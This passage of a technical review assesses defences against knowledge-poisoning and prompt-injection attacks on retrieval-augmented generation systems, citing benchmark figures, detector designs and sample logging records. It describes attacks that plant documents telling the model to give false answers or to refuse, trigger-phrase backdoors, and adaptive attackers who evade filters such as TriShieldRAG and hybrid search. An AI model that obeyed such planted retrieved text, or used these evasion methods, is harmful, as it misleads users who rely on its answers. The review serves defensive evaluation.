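*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of attacks and defences, and it seems to support the view that embedding geometry is not enough. It tested 13 attacks against seven defences on five standard question sets and two enlarged versions of each, with 100 target questions per set for each category of attack. The system retrieved five texts by cosine similarity with Contriever, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

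They conclude that detection-based defences had a negligible effect on most attacks. The table shows how often four of the 13 attacks succeeded on Natural Questions.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity check | Vector-length check | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 60% | 61% | 5% |
| Direct instruction to give a false answer | 94% | 94% | 94% | 3% |
| Direct instruction to refuse to answer | 85% | 85% | 85% | 1% |
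| AgentPoison (refusal when a trigger phrase appears) | 99% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The detection-based category contained only the perplexity and vector-length checks. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's words are under a language model, so it doesn't use the retriever's embeddings. The vector-length check uses only a vector's length, which doesn't affect cosine similarity, so attackers in this benchmark had no reason to produce long vectors. The benchmark didn't test neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance or hub counts, so the conclusion doesn't apply to them.

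The thresholds may also have been too lenient. On Natural Questions, both checks had a false positive rate of 0% but missed nearly every PoisonedRAG text. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of texts in the collection, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. Some of their detection figures are also inconsistent. For three attacks, they report no misses and no false alarms for the perplexity check but an accuracy of 14% to 46%, when it should be 100%. The attack success rates are probably more reliable than the detection figures.

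Other tests gave very different results for the same two checks. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, the perplexity check removed at least 99% of PoisonedRAG documents, but those documents contained strings of meaningless words. The length check removed all of them with the Contriever retriever but at most 2% with DPR, which embeds questions and documents with separate models.

TrustRAG, which the benchmark classes as a hybrid, is the only one of the seven defenses that compares the directions of document vectors. After its clustering stage, the language model checks the remaining texts against its own knowledge. TrustRAG kept the success rate of each of the 13 attacks at or below 6% on Natural Questions. The second stage accounts for some of this, but the result is little evidence that embedding geometry is useless.

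The benchmark does provide a strong argument about false alarms. Its enlarged collections add five or 30 correct texts for each target question, written by GPT-4o-mini and each beginning with the question itself. TrustRAG discarded 46% to 100% of the harmless texts in these collections, depending on the collection and attack. With 30 extra texts per question on Natural Questions, it answered 70% to 73% of questions correctly under the seven attacks that promote false answers. The undefended system answered 74% to 97% correctly under the same attacks, so the defence lowered accuracy in all seven cases.

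A test with 30 texts that all begin with the same question is close to a worst case for a clustering defence, because few real collections contain such a set. The test also shows that extra correct evidence can protect a system without any detector. The success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% with five extra texts and to 3% with 30.

### Checking whether the words are predictable

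GMTP, short for Gradient-based Masked Token Probability, looks for the words that an attacker added to get a document retrieved. Such words often make little sense in context, so a language model should find them hard to guess. The method examines each retrieved document in four steps:

1. It measures how strongly each token affects the document's similarity to the question. For a token $t$ with word embedding $e_t$, this is the length of the gradient, $g_t=\lVert\nabla_{e_t}\,\mathrm{sim}(q,d)\rVert$.
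2. It selects up to ten tokens with the largest gradients, provided they are above the document's average.
3. It hides each selected token and asks BERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words, how probable the original token is.
4. It averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the document if the result is below a threshold.

The threshold is a tenth of the average score for clean documents. On Natural Questions with DPR, clean documents that answered the questions averaged 22.5%, so the threshold was 2.25%. PoisonedRAG documents averaged 0.02%, well below the threshold.

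With the DPR retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents from three attacks, with a false positive rate of about 5% or less. It lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 80% to 3.5% on Natural Questions and from 89.5% to 7.5% on HotpotQA. Another of the attacks, Adversarial Decoding, uses a language model to keep the added words fluent. Perplexity filtering caught only 21% to 62% of its documents because it averages over the whole text, while GMTP caught all of them because it focuses on the few words that contribute most to retrieval.

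Relevant documents can also contain rare but important words. When there was no attack, GMTP lowered a standard measure of retrieval quality from 0.515 to 0.386 with Contriever on MS MARCO. The share of correct answers fell from 71% to 59.5%.

An attacker can also use fewer optimised words. When each document had only one, GMTP removed 50% to 70% of the PoisonedRAG documents that reached the top ten. But planted documents with fewer optimised words are also retrieved less often. On Natural Questions with DPR, 282 of the 1,000 planted documents reached the top ten when each had one optimised word, compared with 773 when each had 30. Those 282 documents still average more than one for each of the 200 questions.

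The greater problem is false text that needs no optimisation. GMTP is good at finding text engineered for the retriever, but it can't tell whether a fluent sentence is false. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* acknowledges that the method may struggle with ordinary false information or biased news, which it did not test. It adds that an attacker cannot ensure a document's retrieval without optimising it. This is true but offers little protection, because neither the false refund policy in Eric's test nor black-box PoisonedRAG needed any optimisation.

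### Reading a reranker's activations

Many retrieval systems use a second model, a reranker, to reorder the retrieved documents. A cross-encoder reranker processes the question and a document together, so it can take into account how words in one relate to words in the other. A retriever's embedding model can't do this because it produces the document's vector before anyone asks the question.

*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes CEG-RAG, a system that uses the reranker's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. CEG-RAG learns from whole sets of retrieved chunks using multi-instance learning. It predicts whether a set is poisoned and which chunks are responsible, then replaces those chunks before the language model writes an answer.

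On MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, CEG-RAG detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of suspicious chunks, with what Moradi and colleagues call a very low false positive rate. It reduced attack success by 88.74% on average. These results cover only one poisoning attack. A classifier trained on one attack may have learned that attack's style, so CEG-RAG would need to be tested on attacks absent from its training data.

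### Watching where the generator looks

A language model assigns attention weights to the words in its context as it writes, and these determine how much each word influences the next one. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that a poisoned document tends to attract an outsized share. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up the attention that each of the $K$ retrieved documents receives and divides it by the document's length. It then converts the results into shares $w_k$ and computes their entropy:

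$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\log w_k$$

$H$ is 1.61 if five documents receive equal shares, and 0.78 if one receives 80% and the others 5% each. D-SCAN feeds $H$ and several similar measures into a linear classifier.

For their tests, Ren and colleagues replaced two of five retrieved documents with PoisonedRAG texts. The table gives the AUROC.

| Questions | One generated answer | Ten generated answers |
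|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| HotpotQA | 0.801 | 0.833 |
| MuSiQue | 0.881 | 0.906 |

D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, which would let an operator find the planted document before it misleads anyone.

All three sets contain questions that combine facts from several documents, so the model must spread its attention across them to answer correctly. A question about the length of a refund window needs only one document, so the model might concentrate on the genuine policy as strongly as it would on a false one. Testing D-SCAN on single-fact questions would show whether it detects poisoned documents or only reliance on one source.

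Ren and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, using ordinary language models as detectors without training them for the task. Qwen2.5-7B came fairly close, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85, but the larger Qwen3-30B reached only 0.54 to 0.57.

### Generator activations

A detector can also examine the activations of the model that writes the answer. *RevPRAG* (2024), an early detector of this kind, reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75 in the D-SCAN tests.

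*RevPRAG* needs labelled examples of attacks. Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, tried to do without them. The method asks the generator to summarise the retrieved documents and measures three things:

- the activations in the generator's last layer
- the embedding of the summary
- TokenSAR, a score for how uncertain the generator was about its words

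It compares these with the values from up to ten sets of clean documents and applies a standard outlier test. Because it uses summaries, the defender doesn't need to know which question the attacker is targeting.

Levi tested this with PoisonedRAG texts for 100 HotpotQA questions. The activations flagged 1,950 of 2,496 poisoned sets (78%), the summary embeddings 1,972 (79%) and TokenSAR 2,010 (81%). TokenSAR flagged every set that either of the others did, so adding activations caught nothing more in this experiment, although Levi describes the three indicators as partly complementary.

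The missing false positive rate is a more serious gap. A test that flagged every set would have caught all 2,496, so a recall of 81% means little unless we know how many clean sets the test also flags. Levi used too few clean sets to measure this and left it for future work.

The two studies also differ on how poison affects a model's confidence. Ren and colleagues found that the generator was more confident in its output when the documents were poisoned, and concluded that checks for uncertainty don't work. Levi attributes TokenSAR's success to greater uncertainty under poisoning. Both used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and PoisonedRAG texts. The task may explain the difference, since a model can confidently repeat one false answer but may be less confident when summarising documents that contradict each other. Levi's outlier test flags both unusually low and unusually high scores,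 so it could work in either case.

### What these methods cost

The alternatives need more access to the models than embedding checks do, and most need more computation for each question.

| Method | Required access | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| GMTP | The retriever's weights, to compute gradients | Gradients and up to ten word predictions for each retrieved document |
| CEG-RAG | The reranker's activations | Running a reranker on the retrieved documents, if the system doesn't already do so |
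| D-SCAN | The generator's attention weights | A small classifier, plus nine more answers for the best results |
| Levi's test | The generator's activations, its token probabilities or only its text, depending on the indicator | A summary, plus reference summaries of clean documents |

A company that rents both its embedding model and its generator from a supplier usually receives only vectors, text and perhaps token probabilities, so it couldn't run GMTP or D-SCAN. It could run a reranker on its own computers, or use Levi's two indicators that don't need activations.

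Speed is less of an obstacle for some of these methods. GMTP added about 20% less delay than the perplexity check and nearly 80% less than defences that call the generator several times. When D-SCAN uses a single answer, it reuses attention weights that the generator computes anyway, although some fast implementations never store these weights.

These methods also work only after retrieval, so they protect individual answers but don't clean the store beforehand. None includes a source for the correct refund window. Giri and colleagues conclude that detecting swapped facts requires outside knowledge, and they suggest Wikidata, a public database of facts. Wikidata could help with a question about a capital city, but checking a company's own policy would require an approved copy to compare against.

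### Embeddings as one signal among several

Defenders of embedding checks can accept most of these objections and still use them, because the checks take so little time. The hub check at ingestion took less than a millisecond per document. The five-signal detector and its accompanying checks took about 14.7 seconds per question, mostly because a language model ran up to 20 comparisons between texts on an ordinary processor. Computing the distance of five existing vectors from their average adds almost no time to that.

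The detector by Giri and colleagues shows how such a combination can work. Besides the embedding signal, it looks for:

- phrases typical of injected instructions
- odd formatting, such as long runs of capitals
- contradictions between the two halves of a document
- contradictions between documents

These produce a poison probability $P$. The system combines it with a score $F$ for how well the documents support the answer and a score $C$ for how well they agree with one another:

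$$T=0.4F+0.35C+0.25(1-P)$$

The system treats the answer as untrustworthy if $T$ falls below 0.5. With these weights, one strong warning can fail to bring $T$ below that threshold. If $F$ and $C$ are both 1, $T$ is still 0.75 when poisoning is rated certain ($P = 1$). The system therefore multiplies $T$ by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.6 as $P$ rises from 0.7 to 1, which lowers $T$ in this example to 0.45.

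On TruthfulQA with a mixture of attacks, the system caught 6 of 15 poisoned cases and raised no false alarms. Its accuracy was 91%, compared with 85% for trusting every answer. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, its accuracy was 73%, below the 85% for trusting every answer. Giri and colleagues showed that an embedding signal is easy to include in a detector, but they did not test the detector without it, so the study does not show whether the signal improves detection.

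It would be safer for a defender to let any signal trigger a closer look and to run text checks on every document that could change an important answer, whatever its embedding looks like. Running text checks only on documents with unusual vectors would save a lot of computation, but it would skip a fluent false policy with an ordinary vector.

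## False alarms, differing collections and attackers who adapt

Much of the disagreement about embedding checks is about how many harmless documents they flag, whether a result on one collection holds on another, and what happens once attackers know about the check. The fullest evidence on false alarms comes from *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation* (Källman and Sjödahl, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Källman and Sjödahl tested whether a fast check of the vectors can pick out the documents that need a slower check of their text.

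### Harmful texts among Swedish public documents

The documents came from the data behind SVEA, a digital assistant for Swedish public-sector workers. The larger of two collections held 16,828 chunks from 86 government documents, and the smaller held 5,537 chunks from 692 documents of the media authority, Mediemyndigheten.

Källman and Sjödahl planted two kinds of harmful text, prompt injections and hate speech, and tested each separately. They took the prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override a language model's own, from an existing dataset and put 300 into the government collection and 92 into the smaller one. To make the hate speech, they had a language model without the usual refusals rewrite genuine chunks, which gave 288 chunks for the government collection and 83 for the smaller one.

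The anomaly detectors were HDBSCAN and Isolation Forest. HDBSCAN flags points outside every cluster, and an addition to it also flags unusual points at the edges of clusters. Isolation Forest flags points that random cuts quickly separate from the rest. Both ran on vectors that the UMAP algorithm had compressed to fewer dimensions. For comparison, Källman and Sjödahl ran two ready-made text classifiers, one for each kind of harmful text. In the two-stage versions, a classifier examined only the chunks that an anomaly detector had flagged.

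The table shows the results on the government collection.

| Planted text | Method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections | HDBSCAN | 39.0% | 36.8% | 1.9% | 0.036 | 66 |
| Prompt injections | Isolation Forest | 22.7% | 21.4% | 1.9% | 0.035 | 52 |
| Prompt injections | Classifier | 64.0% | 1.0% | 55.0% | 0.592 | 2,073 |
| Prompt injections | HDBSCAN, then classifier | 28.3% | 0.7% | 42.1% | 0.339 | 825 |
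| Prompt injections | Isolation Forest, then classifier | 13.3% | 0.1% | 63.5% | 0.220 | 440 |
| Hate speech | HDBSCAN | 49.6% | 24.6% | 3.1% | 0.058 | 66 |
| Hate speech | Isolation Forest | 10.1% | 11.1% | 1.4% | 0.025 | 49 |
| Hate speech | Classifier | 57.3% | 1.0% | 47.1% | 0.517 | 2,196 |
| Hate speech | HDBSCAN, then classifier | 35.1% | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.478 | 270 |
| Hate speech | Isolation Forest, then classifier | 5.9% | 0.1% | 65.4% | 0.108 | 427 |

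A detector that flags chunks at random has a recall equal to its false positive rate, and the two rates are close in three of the four results for anomaly detectors alone. In the prompt-injection test, HDBSCAN flagged roughly 6,300 chunks, of which 117 were harmful. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 110. Isolation Forest flagged hate speech slightly less often than it flagged harmless text. Only HDBSCAN on hate speech did clearly better than chance, with a recall twice its false positive rate.

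Even these results are probably too optimistic, because Källman and Sjödahl tuned the detectors using the correct answers. They ran 50 trials of different settings and kept the settings that best separated the planted chunks from the rest. They warn that the results may therefore not generalise. A real defender doesn't know which documents are harmful and would have to guess the settings. The tuning gave recall more weight than precision, which helps explain why HDBSCAN flagged over a third of the collection, but not why harmless chunks were almost as likely as prompt injections to be flagged.

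One possible explanation is that the 300 similar prompt injections formed their own clusters, which HDBSCAN would treat as normal. To allow for this, Källman and Sjödahl also passed a few chunks from every cluster to the classifier, which checked the whole cluster if it flagged any of them. In the prompt-injection test on the government collection, this method identified none of the ten clusters as malicious, so either the explanation is wrong or the samples missed the harmful chunks. The hate speech was rewritten government text, so much of it may have stayed near the originals.

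The thesis is strong evidence against using these two detectors in this way, but weaker evidence against position scores in general. Compressing the vectors may have removed some of the differences that a detector needs. The detectors also learned what was normal from a collection that already contained the harmful texts. Xian and colleagues, whose detector did far better, used full vectors and a clean reference set. Unlike the planted texts in most poisoning research, those in the thesis were not designed to match a particular question.

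### Whether to filter before checking the text

With HDBSCAN as the first stage, 61% of the prompt injections never reached the classifier, and the combination caught 28% of them. Running the classifier on a random 37% of the collection would have caught about 24%, so HDBSCAN was little better than random selection for prompt injections. It was more useful for hate speech, where the combination reached 35% recall in an eighth of the time a full scan took.

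Källman and Sjödahl recommend a two-stage system because it is faster, but the full scan for prompt injections took only 35 minutes on one graphics card, or about 0.12 seconds per chunk. Each chunk needs this check only once, before it becomes searchable, so users wouldn't notice the delay. For a collection of this size, the time saved seems a poor reason to lose more than half of the detections.

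The comparison understates the time the classifiers need. They don't work on Swedish text, so Källman and Sjödahl translated every chunk into English and left the translation time out of the results. A Swedish classifier would remove the need for translation, but they found none. Each new kind of attack would also need its own classifier, and neither of the two in the thesis would detect a false refund window.

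### A thousand false alarms for five poisoned documents

Harmful chunks made up nearly 2% of the government collection in the thesis. In a real collection they are likely to be far rarer, and precision falls as they become rarer. If a share $\pi$ of the documents is harmful, a detector with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ has a precision of

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose an attacker has planted five documents in a collection of a million. A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.001, far better than any in the thesis, would usually catch four or five of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision would be about 0.45%. At one minute per document, a reviewer would need around 17 hours to check the alerts.

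Higher false positive rates produce too many alerts to handle. The 95th-percentile threshold that Xian and colleagues used would produce about 50,000 false alarms in the same collection, and HDBSCAN's false positive rate on prompt injections would produce 368,000. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 4.5 in a million.

This calculation applies to scanning a whole collection for a single small attack. If a company adds 1,000 chunks a day and checks each one on arrival, a false positive rate of 0.001 means one false alarm a day. Reviewers can also keep a list of documents they have cleared, so a repeated scan can take less work than the first. The same detector could therefore be impractical for auditing a large old archive but usable for checking new documents.

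A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If the 1,000 false alarms and 4.5 hits went to a classifier with a recall of 64% and a false positive rate of 1%, about ten false alarms and three hits would remain. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors, which may not be true, because a badly extracted PDF could trigger both.

Hub detection may raise far fewer false alarms. None of the million clean web passages in the audit by Habler and colleagues reached their suggested threshold, although it isn't clear that hubs in a collection that large would reach it either. An equally large audit of Mahalanobis distance or neighbour distance, with a few planted documents, would show whether position scores can achieve a similarly low rate of false alarms.

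### When the filter itself causes wrong answers

Filters that work during retrieval usually discard documents without human review, so their false alarms reduce the number of correct answers instead of wasting staff time. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms in a defence whose last step has three language models vote on the answer. When the models disagree, the system drops the document it rates least trustworthy and tries again. With no poisoned documents present, it discarded a clean document for 11 of 100 questions, mainly because the models had worded the same fact differently.

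Attack success rate can hide this kind of damage. If a defence prevents ten wrong answers but causes five others, the rate shows only the net improvement. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compare answers to the same question with and without poison, and with and without the defence. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, they found that existing defences prevented some attacks but also introduced answers containing the attacker's target that had not appeared without the defence. The ranking of the defences also depended on the definition of a successful attack, such as whether it included answers that mentioned the false answer only to reject it.

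Results from all four conditions would show whether a filter does more good than harm. Ideally, the tests would use a company's own questions, which models can't answer from memory.

### How much depends on the collection

In the Swedish thesis, the text classifiers also did worse on the media authority's documents, with a false positive rate of 10%, ten times the rate on the government collection. Their precision on prompt injections fell from 55% to 12%. HDBSCAN flagged 62% of the prompt injections and 58% of the harmless chunks. Källman and Sjödahl suggest that the collection was harder because its documents were more varied and its chunks shorter, averaging 130 tokens compared with 240. They didn't vary these properties separately, so the cause is uncertain.

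Thornton studied differences between collections more directly, using 67,941 posts from a security forum and 96,561 Wikipedia articles. Each attack planted two documents. One looked harmless and linked the attack to ordinary subjects, and the other contained harmful instructions, such as how to get around a login system. An attack counted as successful if the target question retrieved both documents and fewer than 30% of harmless test queries retrieved them.

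The table shows the best F1 that each detection method achieved.

| Method | Wikipedia | Security forum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare keywords | 0.400 | 0.010 | 40 |
| Distance from the centroid | 0.182 | 0.014 | 13 |
| Documents often retrieved together | 0.182 | 0.003 | 62 |
| Query pattern differential (QPD) | 0.632 | 0.171 | 3.7 |

Every method except QPD (the share of a document's retrievals that come from sensitive queries) scored 13 to 62 times higher on Wikipedia than on the forum. Thornton's plausible explanation is that attack words such as "bypass" and "injection" don't stand out in the forum's ordinary vocabulary. A detector tested only on general knowledge could therefore fail on the specialised collections that companies use.

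The ratios exaggerate the importance of the difference, though. A centroid score with an F1 of 0.182 is already poor, so a ratio of 13 mostly reflects a drop from poor detection to useless detection.

QPD was the best method on both collections. With the threshold set to flag one harmless document in 10,000, it caught 67% of the planted documents on Wikipedia and 17% on the forum. It would raise fewer than ten false alarms each time it scored either whole collection, which is a manageable workload, but it would miss most attacks on the forum.

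QPD should work best on documents that harmless queries rarely retrieve. Its success on Wikipedia is surprising because the harmless test queries there retrieved the planted documents 50% to 70% of the time. Most Wikipedia articles never appear for any security-related query, which may have helped, because being retrieved at all would set a document apart.

The samples are also very small. The comparison used nine attacks per collection, with three trials of each of three scenarios. A recall of 17% suggests that the detection test may have included as few as six planted documents, so finding one more or one fewer would change the result considerably. Thornton also reports inconsistent figures. The keyword method is said to have caught two-thirds of the planted forum documents with 68 false alarms, which would give an F1 of at least 0.10 with six or more planted documents, but the best F1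 in the table is 0.010. The study is good evidence that results can differ between collections, but not of the exact ratios.

The attacks also behaved differently on Wikipedia. Both documents reached the results in all nine attacks, but harmless queries retrieved them too often for any attack to count as successful. A larger test of 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 articles gave the same result. Thornton concludes that the collection was the defence. However, the harmful instructions reached the results every time, so an attacker who didn't care about staying hidden would have achieved the main goal. The collection protects users only if somebody notices that the documents keep appearing.

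In a third collection, 156,777 documents from a network security company, three attacks written for other collections failed, while three written for this one ranked first or second. The embedding model changed along with the documents, so it is unclear which mattered. Either way, an attacker who can reproduce the target system has a considerable advantage.

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* found that a check on vector length can work perfectly with one embedding model and almost never with another. Mohanty and colleagues measured what share of the retrieved documents could be poisoned before their trust ranking started to favour the poison. They had predicted a limit of 50% for every collection, but measured 21% for Natural Questions, and 25% and 56% for two others. With five retrieved documents, a limit of 21% allows only one poisoned document.

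To find out what makes a collection difficult, researchers would need to fix a detector's threshold in advance and run it on many collections, changing one property at a time, such as subject range or chunk length. Until they do, a company should treat a published recall figure as a reason to test the detector on its own documents, not as an estimate of how well it will work on them.

### Adding keyword search

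Thornton's main recommendation is a change to the search itself, because none of the detectors worked well on the forum. Hybrid search combines vector similarity with BM25, a standard keyword score that rewards documents for containing the query's rarer words. After scaling both scores to between 0 and 1 for each query, the combined score is

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

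Here $\hat v$ is the vector score, $\hat b$ is the keyword score and $\alpha$ is the weight given to vectors. When $\alpha=0.7$, a document with a vector score of 0.95 and a keyword score of 0.10 gets about 0.70. A legitimate document that scores 0.80 on both gets 0.80 and ranks higher, although it would have ranked lower under vector search alone.

Thornton ran 50 attacks on the security forum and counted how often both planted documents reached the top five. This happened in 19 attacks (38%) with vector search and in none with hybrid search, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Thornton had optimised the documents' vectors but not their keywords. Adding keywords to the documents afterwards didn't help the attacks in any of 25 configurations.

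The drop from 19 to zero is too large to be chance, but with zero in 50, the true rate could still be a few per cent. The measure also counts only attacks where both documents appear, although one of them contains all the harmful instructions. With vector search, at least one of the two appeared in 36 of the 50 attacks. Thornton gives no such figure for hybrid search, so it may still have retrieved some of the harmful documents.

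Hybrid search is also unlikely to stop simpler attacks. Black-box PoisonedRAG pastes the question into the document, and Eric's false refund policy repeated the question's wording, so both should get high keyword scores. Hybrid search works against attackers who gain similarity without using the query's words. On Wikipedia, hybrid search made no difference to retrieval, and both planted documents reached the results in all 25 attacks.

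### What attackers recover by adapting

Thornton also tested attackers who optimised for both parts of hybrid search at once. They got both documents into the results in all 25 attempts and succeeded overall in 20% to 44% of them, depending on $\alpha$. Thornton compares this range with the 38% for vector search, but the 38% counts only retrieval. Overall success also requires the documents to stay hidden, and by that measure the original attacks on vector search succeeded 6% of the time. The adapted attacks therefore succeeded more often against hybrid search than the original attacks did against vector search alone.

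Part of this may be due to the test, which used a sample of 2,000 of the forum's 67,941 posts, so the planted documents had fewer genuine posts to outrank. Running the adapted attack on the full forum, with and without hybrid search, would give a fair comparison.

The results also don't support Thornton's advice to set $\alpha$ to 0.5 or less. The adapted attacks succeeded 20% of the time at 0.7, 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3, while all three settings stopped the original attacks equally well.

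Several papers on other defences include adaptive tests. The table gives the attack success rate in each case.

| Defence | No defence | Defence, unaware attacker | Defence, adapted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardRAG (HotpotQA) | 77% | 6% | 23% |
| RAGDefender (MS MARCO) | 97% | 4–10% | 15% |
| ProGRank (three question sets) | 68–88% | 0–3% | 2–5% |
| TriShieldRAG (Natural Questions) | 79%, or 56% for the adapted attack | 1% | 62% |

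GuardRAG, the clustering filter, performed well when Jiao and colleagues divided the planted documents into two different groups, and attack success was 6%. The 23% in the table is from a test with a stronger attacker who had full knowledge of the filter. In that test, the filter still removed 72% of the planted documents, but only 64% of answers were correct.

Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender, which also looks for similar passages, against several kinds of rewording, and attack success stayed between 8% and 13%. In a separate test on Natural Questions, the attacker planted several groups of passages, each supporting a different false answer. This attack succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence. Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

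*ProGRank* (2026) describes the most resilient of the four defences. The defence makes small random changes inside the retriever and lowers the rank of documents whose match to the question is unstable. Attackers who designed their documents to evade it gained only one or two percentage points. But each question had a pool of just 50 clean passages, so the result may not hold in a full-sized collection. Like GMTP, the method needs access to the retriever's internals.

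TriShieldRAG did worst. It screens new documents, re-ranks retrieved ones by how trustworthy they appear and then has the three language models vote. It looked almost perfect against an unaware attacker, but Mohanty and colleagues found that a single indicator in the first layer provided nearly all of the protection. Small changes in presentation, without altering the false text, got all 500 planted documents past the screen. The other layers then favoured the poisoned documents because those documents agreed with one another. On Natural Questions, the system did slightly worse than no defence, and on HotpotQA it made practically no difference (85% compared with 86%).

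The TriShieldRAG screen checks text, not embeddings, so its failure should also concern sceptics of embedding checks. A check on particular words or formats may be even easier to avoid than one on vectors, although a document's words arguably reveal more than its vector. The result also shows the danger of adding layers that rely on the same evidence. All three language models read the same retrieved documents, and their agreement was highest, at 0.96, when every document was poisoned and 99% of answers were wrong.

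The evidence is mixed on whether documents that avoid detection are also less effective, as defenders sometimes argue. With no defence in place, the attack adapted to evade TriShieldRAG succeeded 56% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 79% for the ordinary attack, but on HotpotQA its success rate was only three percentage points lower. The attack adapted to evade GuardRAG was as successful against an undefended system as the ordinary one. There is better evidence of a trade-off for hubs built to affect many answers.

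The tests also vary greatly in how hard the attackers tried to evade detection. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that its defence, RAGuard, remained highly effective on five datasets when GPT-4 or human writers rephrased the poisoned texts. Rephrasing is a useful basic test, but it doesn't use knowledge of what the detector measures. Thornton's attack and the stronger attack on GuardRAG used that knowledge, and both recovered much more of their success than reworded attacks usually did.

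In nearly all of these tests, the people who built or recommended a defence also designed the attacks on it. They know its weaknesses best but have little reason to spend months exploiting them. Tests by independent attackers with full access to the detector would be more convincing, especially for Cisco's hub scanner, because Habler and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

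## What must be logged, and what the logs cost

A company that wants to run any of these detectors on its own documents needs telemetry, meaning records of what the retrieval system stored, how it embedded each chunk and which chunks each query retrieved. An operator can recompute some of this later, for example a chunk's vector from its text and the original embedding model. But if the collection has changed and nobody recorded the search results, there is usually no way to find out which chunks a past query retrieved.

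### The fields each detector needs

The table lists what to record for each kind of check. A tenant is a customer or department whose documents the system keeps separate from everyone else's. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so identical texts have identical hashes.

| Purpose | Record when storing a chunk | Record for each query |
|---|---|---|
| Position scores and batch tests | Vector, text hash, source, time, versions of the embedding model and chunker | Nothing |
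| Groups across the whole store | The same fields, plus author | Nothing |
| Groups within one result list | Vector | Ranked chunk identifiers |
| Hub counts | Chunk identifier, tenant | Query vector (or a sample of them), ranked identifiers, scores, filters, tenant |
| Query patterns and sudden spikes | Time of the last change | Subject or sensitivity label, time, ranked identifiers, a code for the user |
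| Investigation | Source document and its version, approval, deletions, index rebuilds | Answer identifier, chunks sent to the language model, index version |

Position scores don't use the source or author, but a reviewer needs both to act on an alert. If one chunk turns out to be malicious, the next step is to check everything else from the same contributor. The time of storage helps the reviewer spot slow attacks, such as five copies submitted over five weeks.

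The text hash reveals exact copies and can also show that somebody changed a chunk's text without updating its vector. But an ordinary hash doesn't hide predictable text, because anyone can hash guesses such as "30 days" and "60 days" until one matches. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it requires a secret key.

Interpreting hub counts requires logging each query's tenant and filters, because most queries may be unable to retrieve a given chunk. Suppose a system answers 10,000 queries a day, 200 of them from one customer, and a chunk visible only to that customer appears in 150 result lists. Without the tenant field, the chunk would look fairly harmless because it appears in only 1.5% of all result lists, but it appears in 75% of the lists for queries that could retrieve it.

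The log should also show whether the system applied the tenant filter during the search or after it. As Eric points out in the vector database tutorial, some systems search the whole index and then remove other tenants' documents, which can leave fewer than k results. Someone reading the log could mistake a short result list for a gap in the collection. According to Eric, OWASP's 2026 entry recommends putting the tenant restriction in the index query itself.

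### An ingestion record and a retrieval record

These two invented records are based on the refund example. The first describes a chunk entering the store:

```json
{
  "event": "chunk_stored",
  "time": "2026-11-03T09:14:22Z",
  "tenant": "alpha",
  "chunk_id": "c-48213",
  "document": "refund-policy",
  "document_version": 2,
  "source": "shared-drive/policies/refunds",
  "author": "external-editor-17",
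  "approved_by": null,
  "text_hash": "keyed:9f2c71e0",
  "chunker": "paragraph-v1",
  "embedding_model": "example-embed-2.1",
  "vector_ref": "vectors/c-48213/v2",
  "anomaly_score": 0.31,
  "alert_threshold": 0.52,
  "decision": "made_searchable"
}
```

The other describes a query that retrieved it:

```json
{
  "event": "retrieval",
  "time": "2026-11-05T15:40:07Z",
  "tenant": "alpha",
  "user_code": "u-5c1e",
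  "answer_id": "a-7730195",
  "query_text_ref": "restricted/q-7730195",
  "query_vector_ref": "vectors/q-7730195",
  "embedding_model": "example-embed-2.1",
  "index_version": "2026-11-03-b",
  "filter": "tenant = alpha",
  "filter_applied": "during_search",
  "k": 2,
  "results": [
    {"rank": 1, "chunk_id": "c-48213", "score": 0.783, "sent_to_model": true},
    {"rank": 2, "chunk_id": "c-10277", "score": 0.716, "sent_to_model": true}
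  ]
}
```

Suppose a customer complains about being promised a 180-day refund window. An investigator uses the answer identifier to find the two chunks behind the answer, and the ingestion record for the first lists an external editor as the submitter and no approval. The investigator can then search the retrieval records for every other answer that used the chunk, and the ingestion records for everything else the editor submitted.

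The document's anomaly score in the example was below the threshold, so the detector missed it. Logging the scores of documents that pass is still worthwhile, because the operator can then see how far the threshold would have to fall to catch the attack and how many harmless documents would raise alerts at that level.

The `sent_to_model` field matters in systems that filter or rerank results. A clustering filter may remove a chunk that the database returned, and the removed chunk couldn't have influenced the answer.

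### Why two embedding models cannot share a baseline

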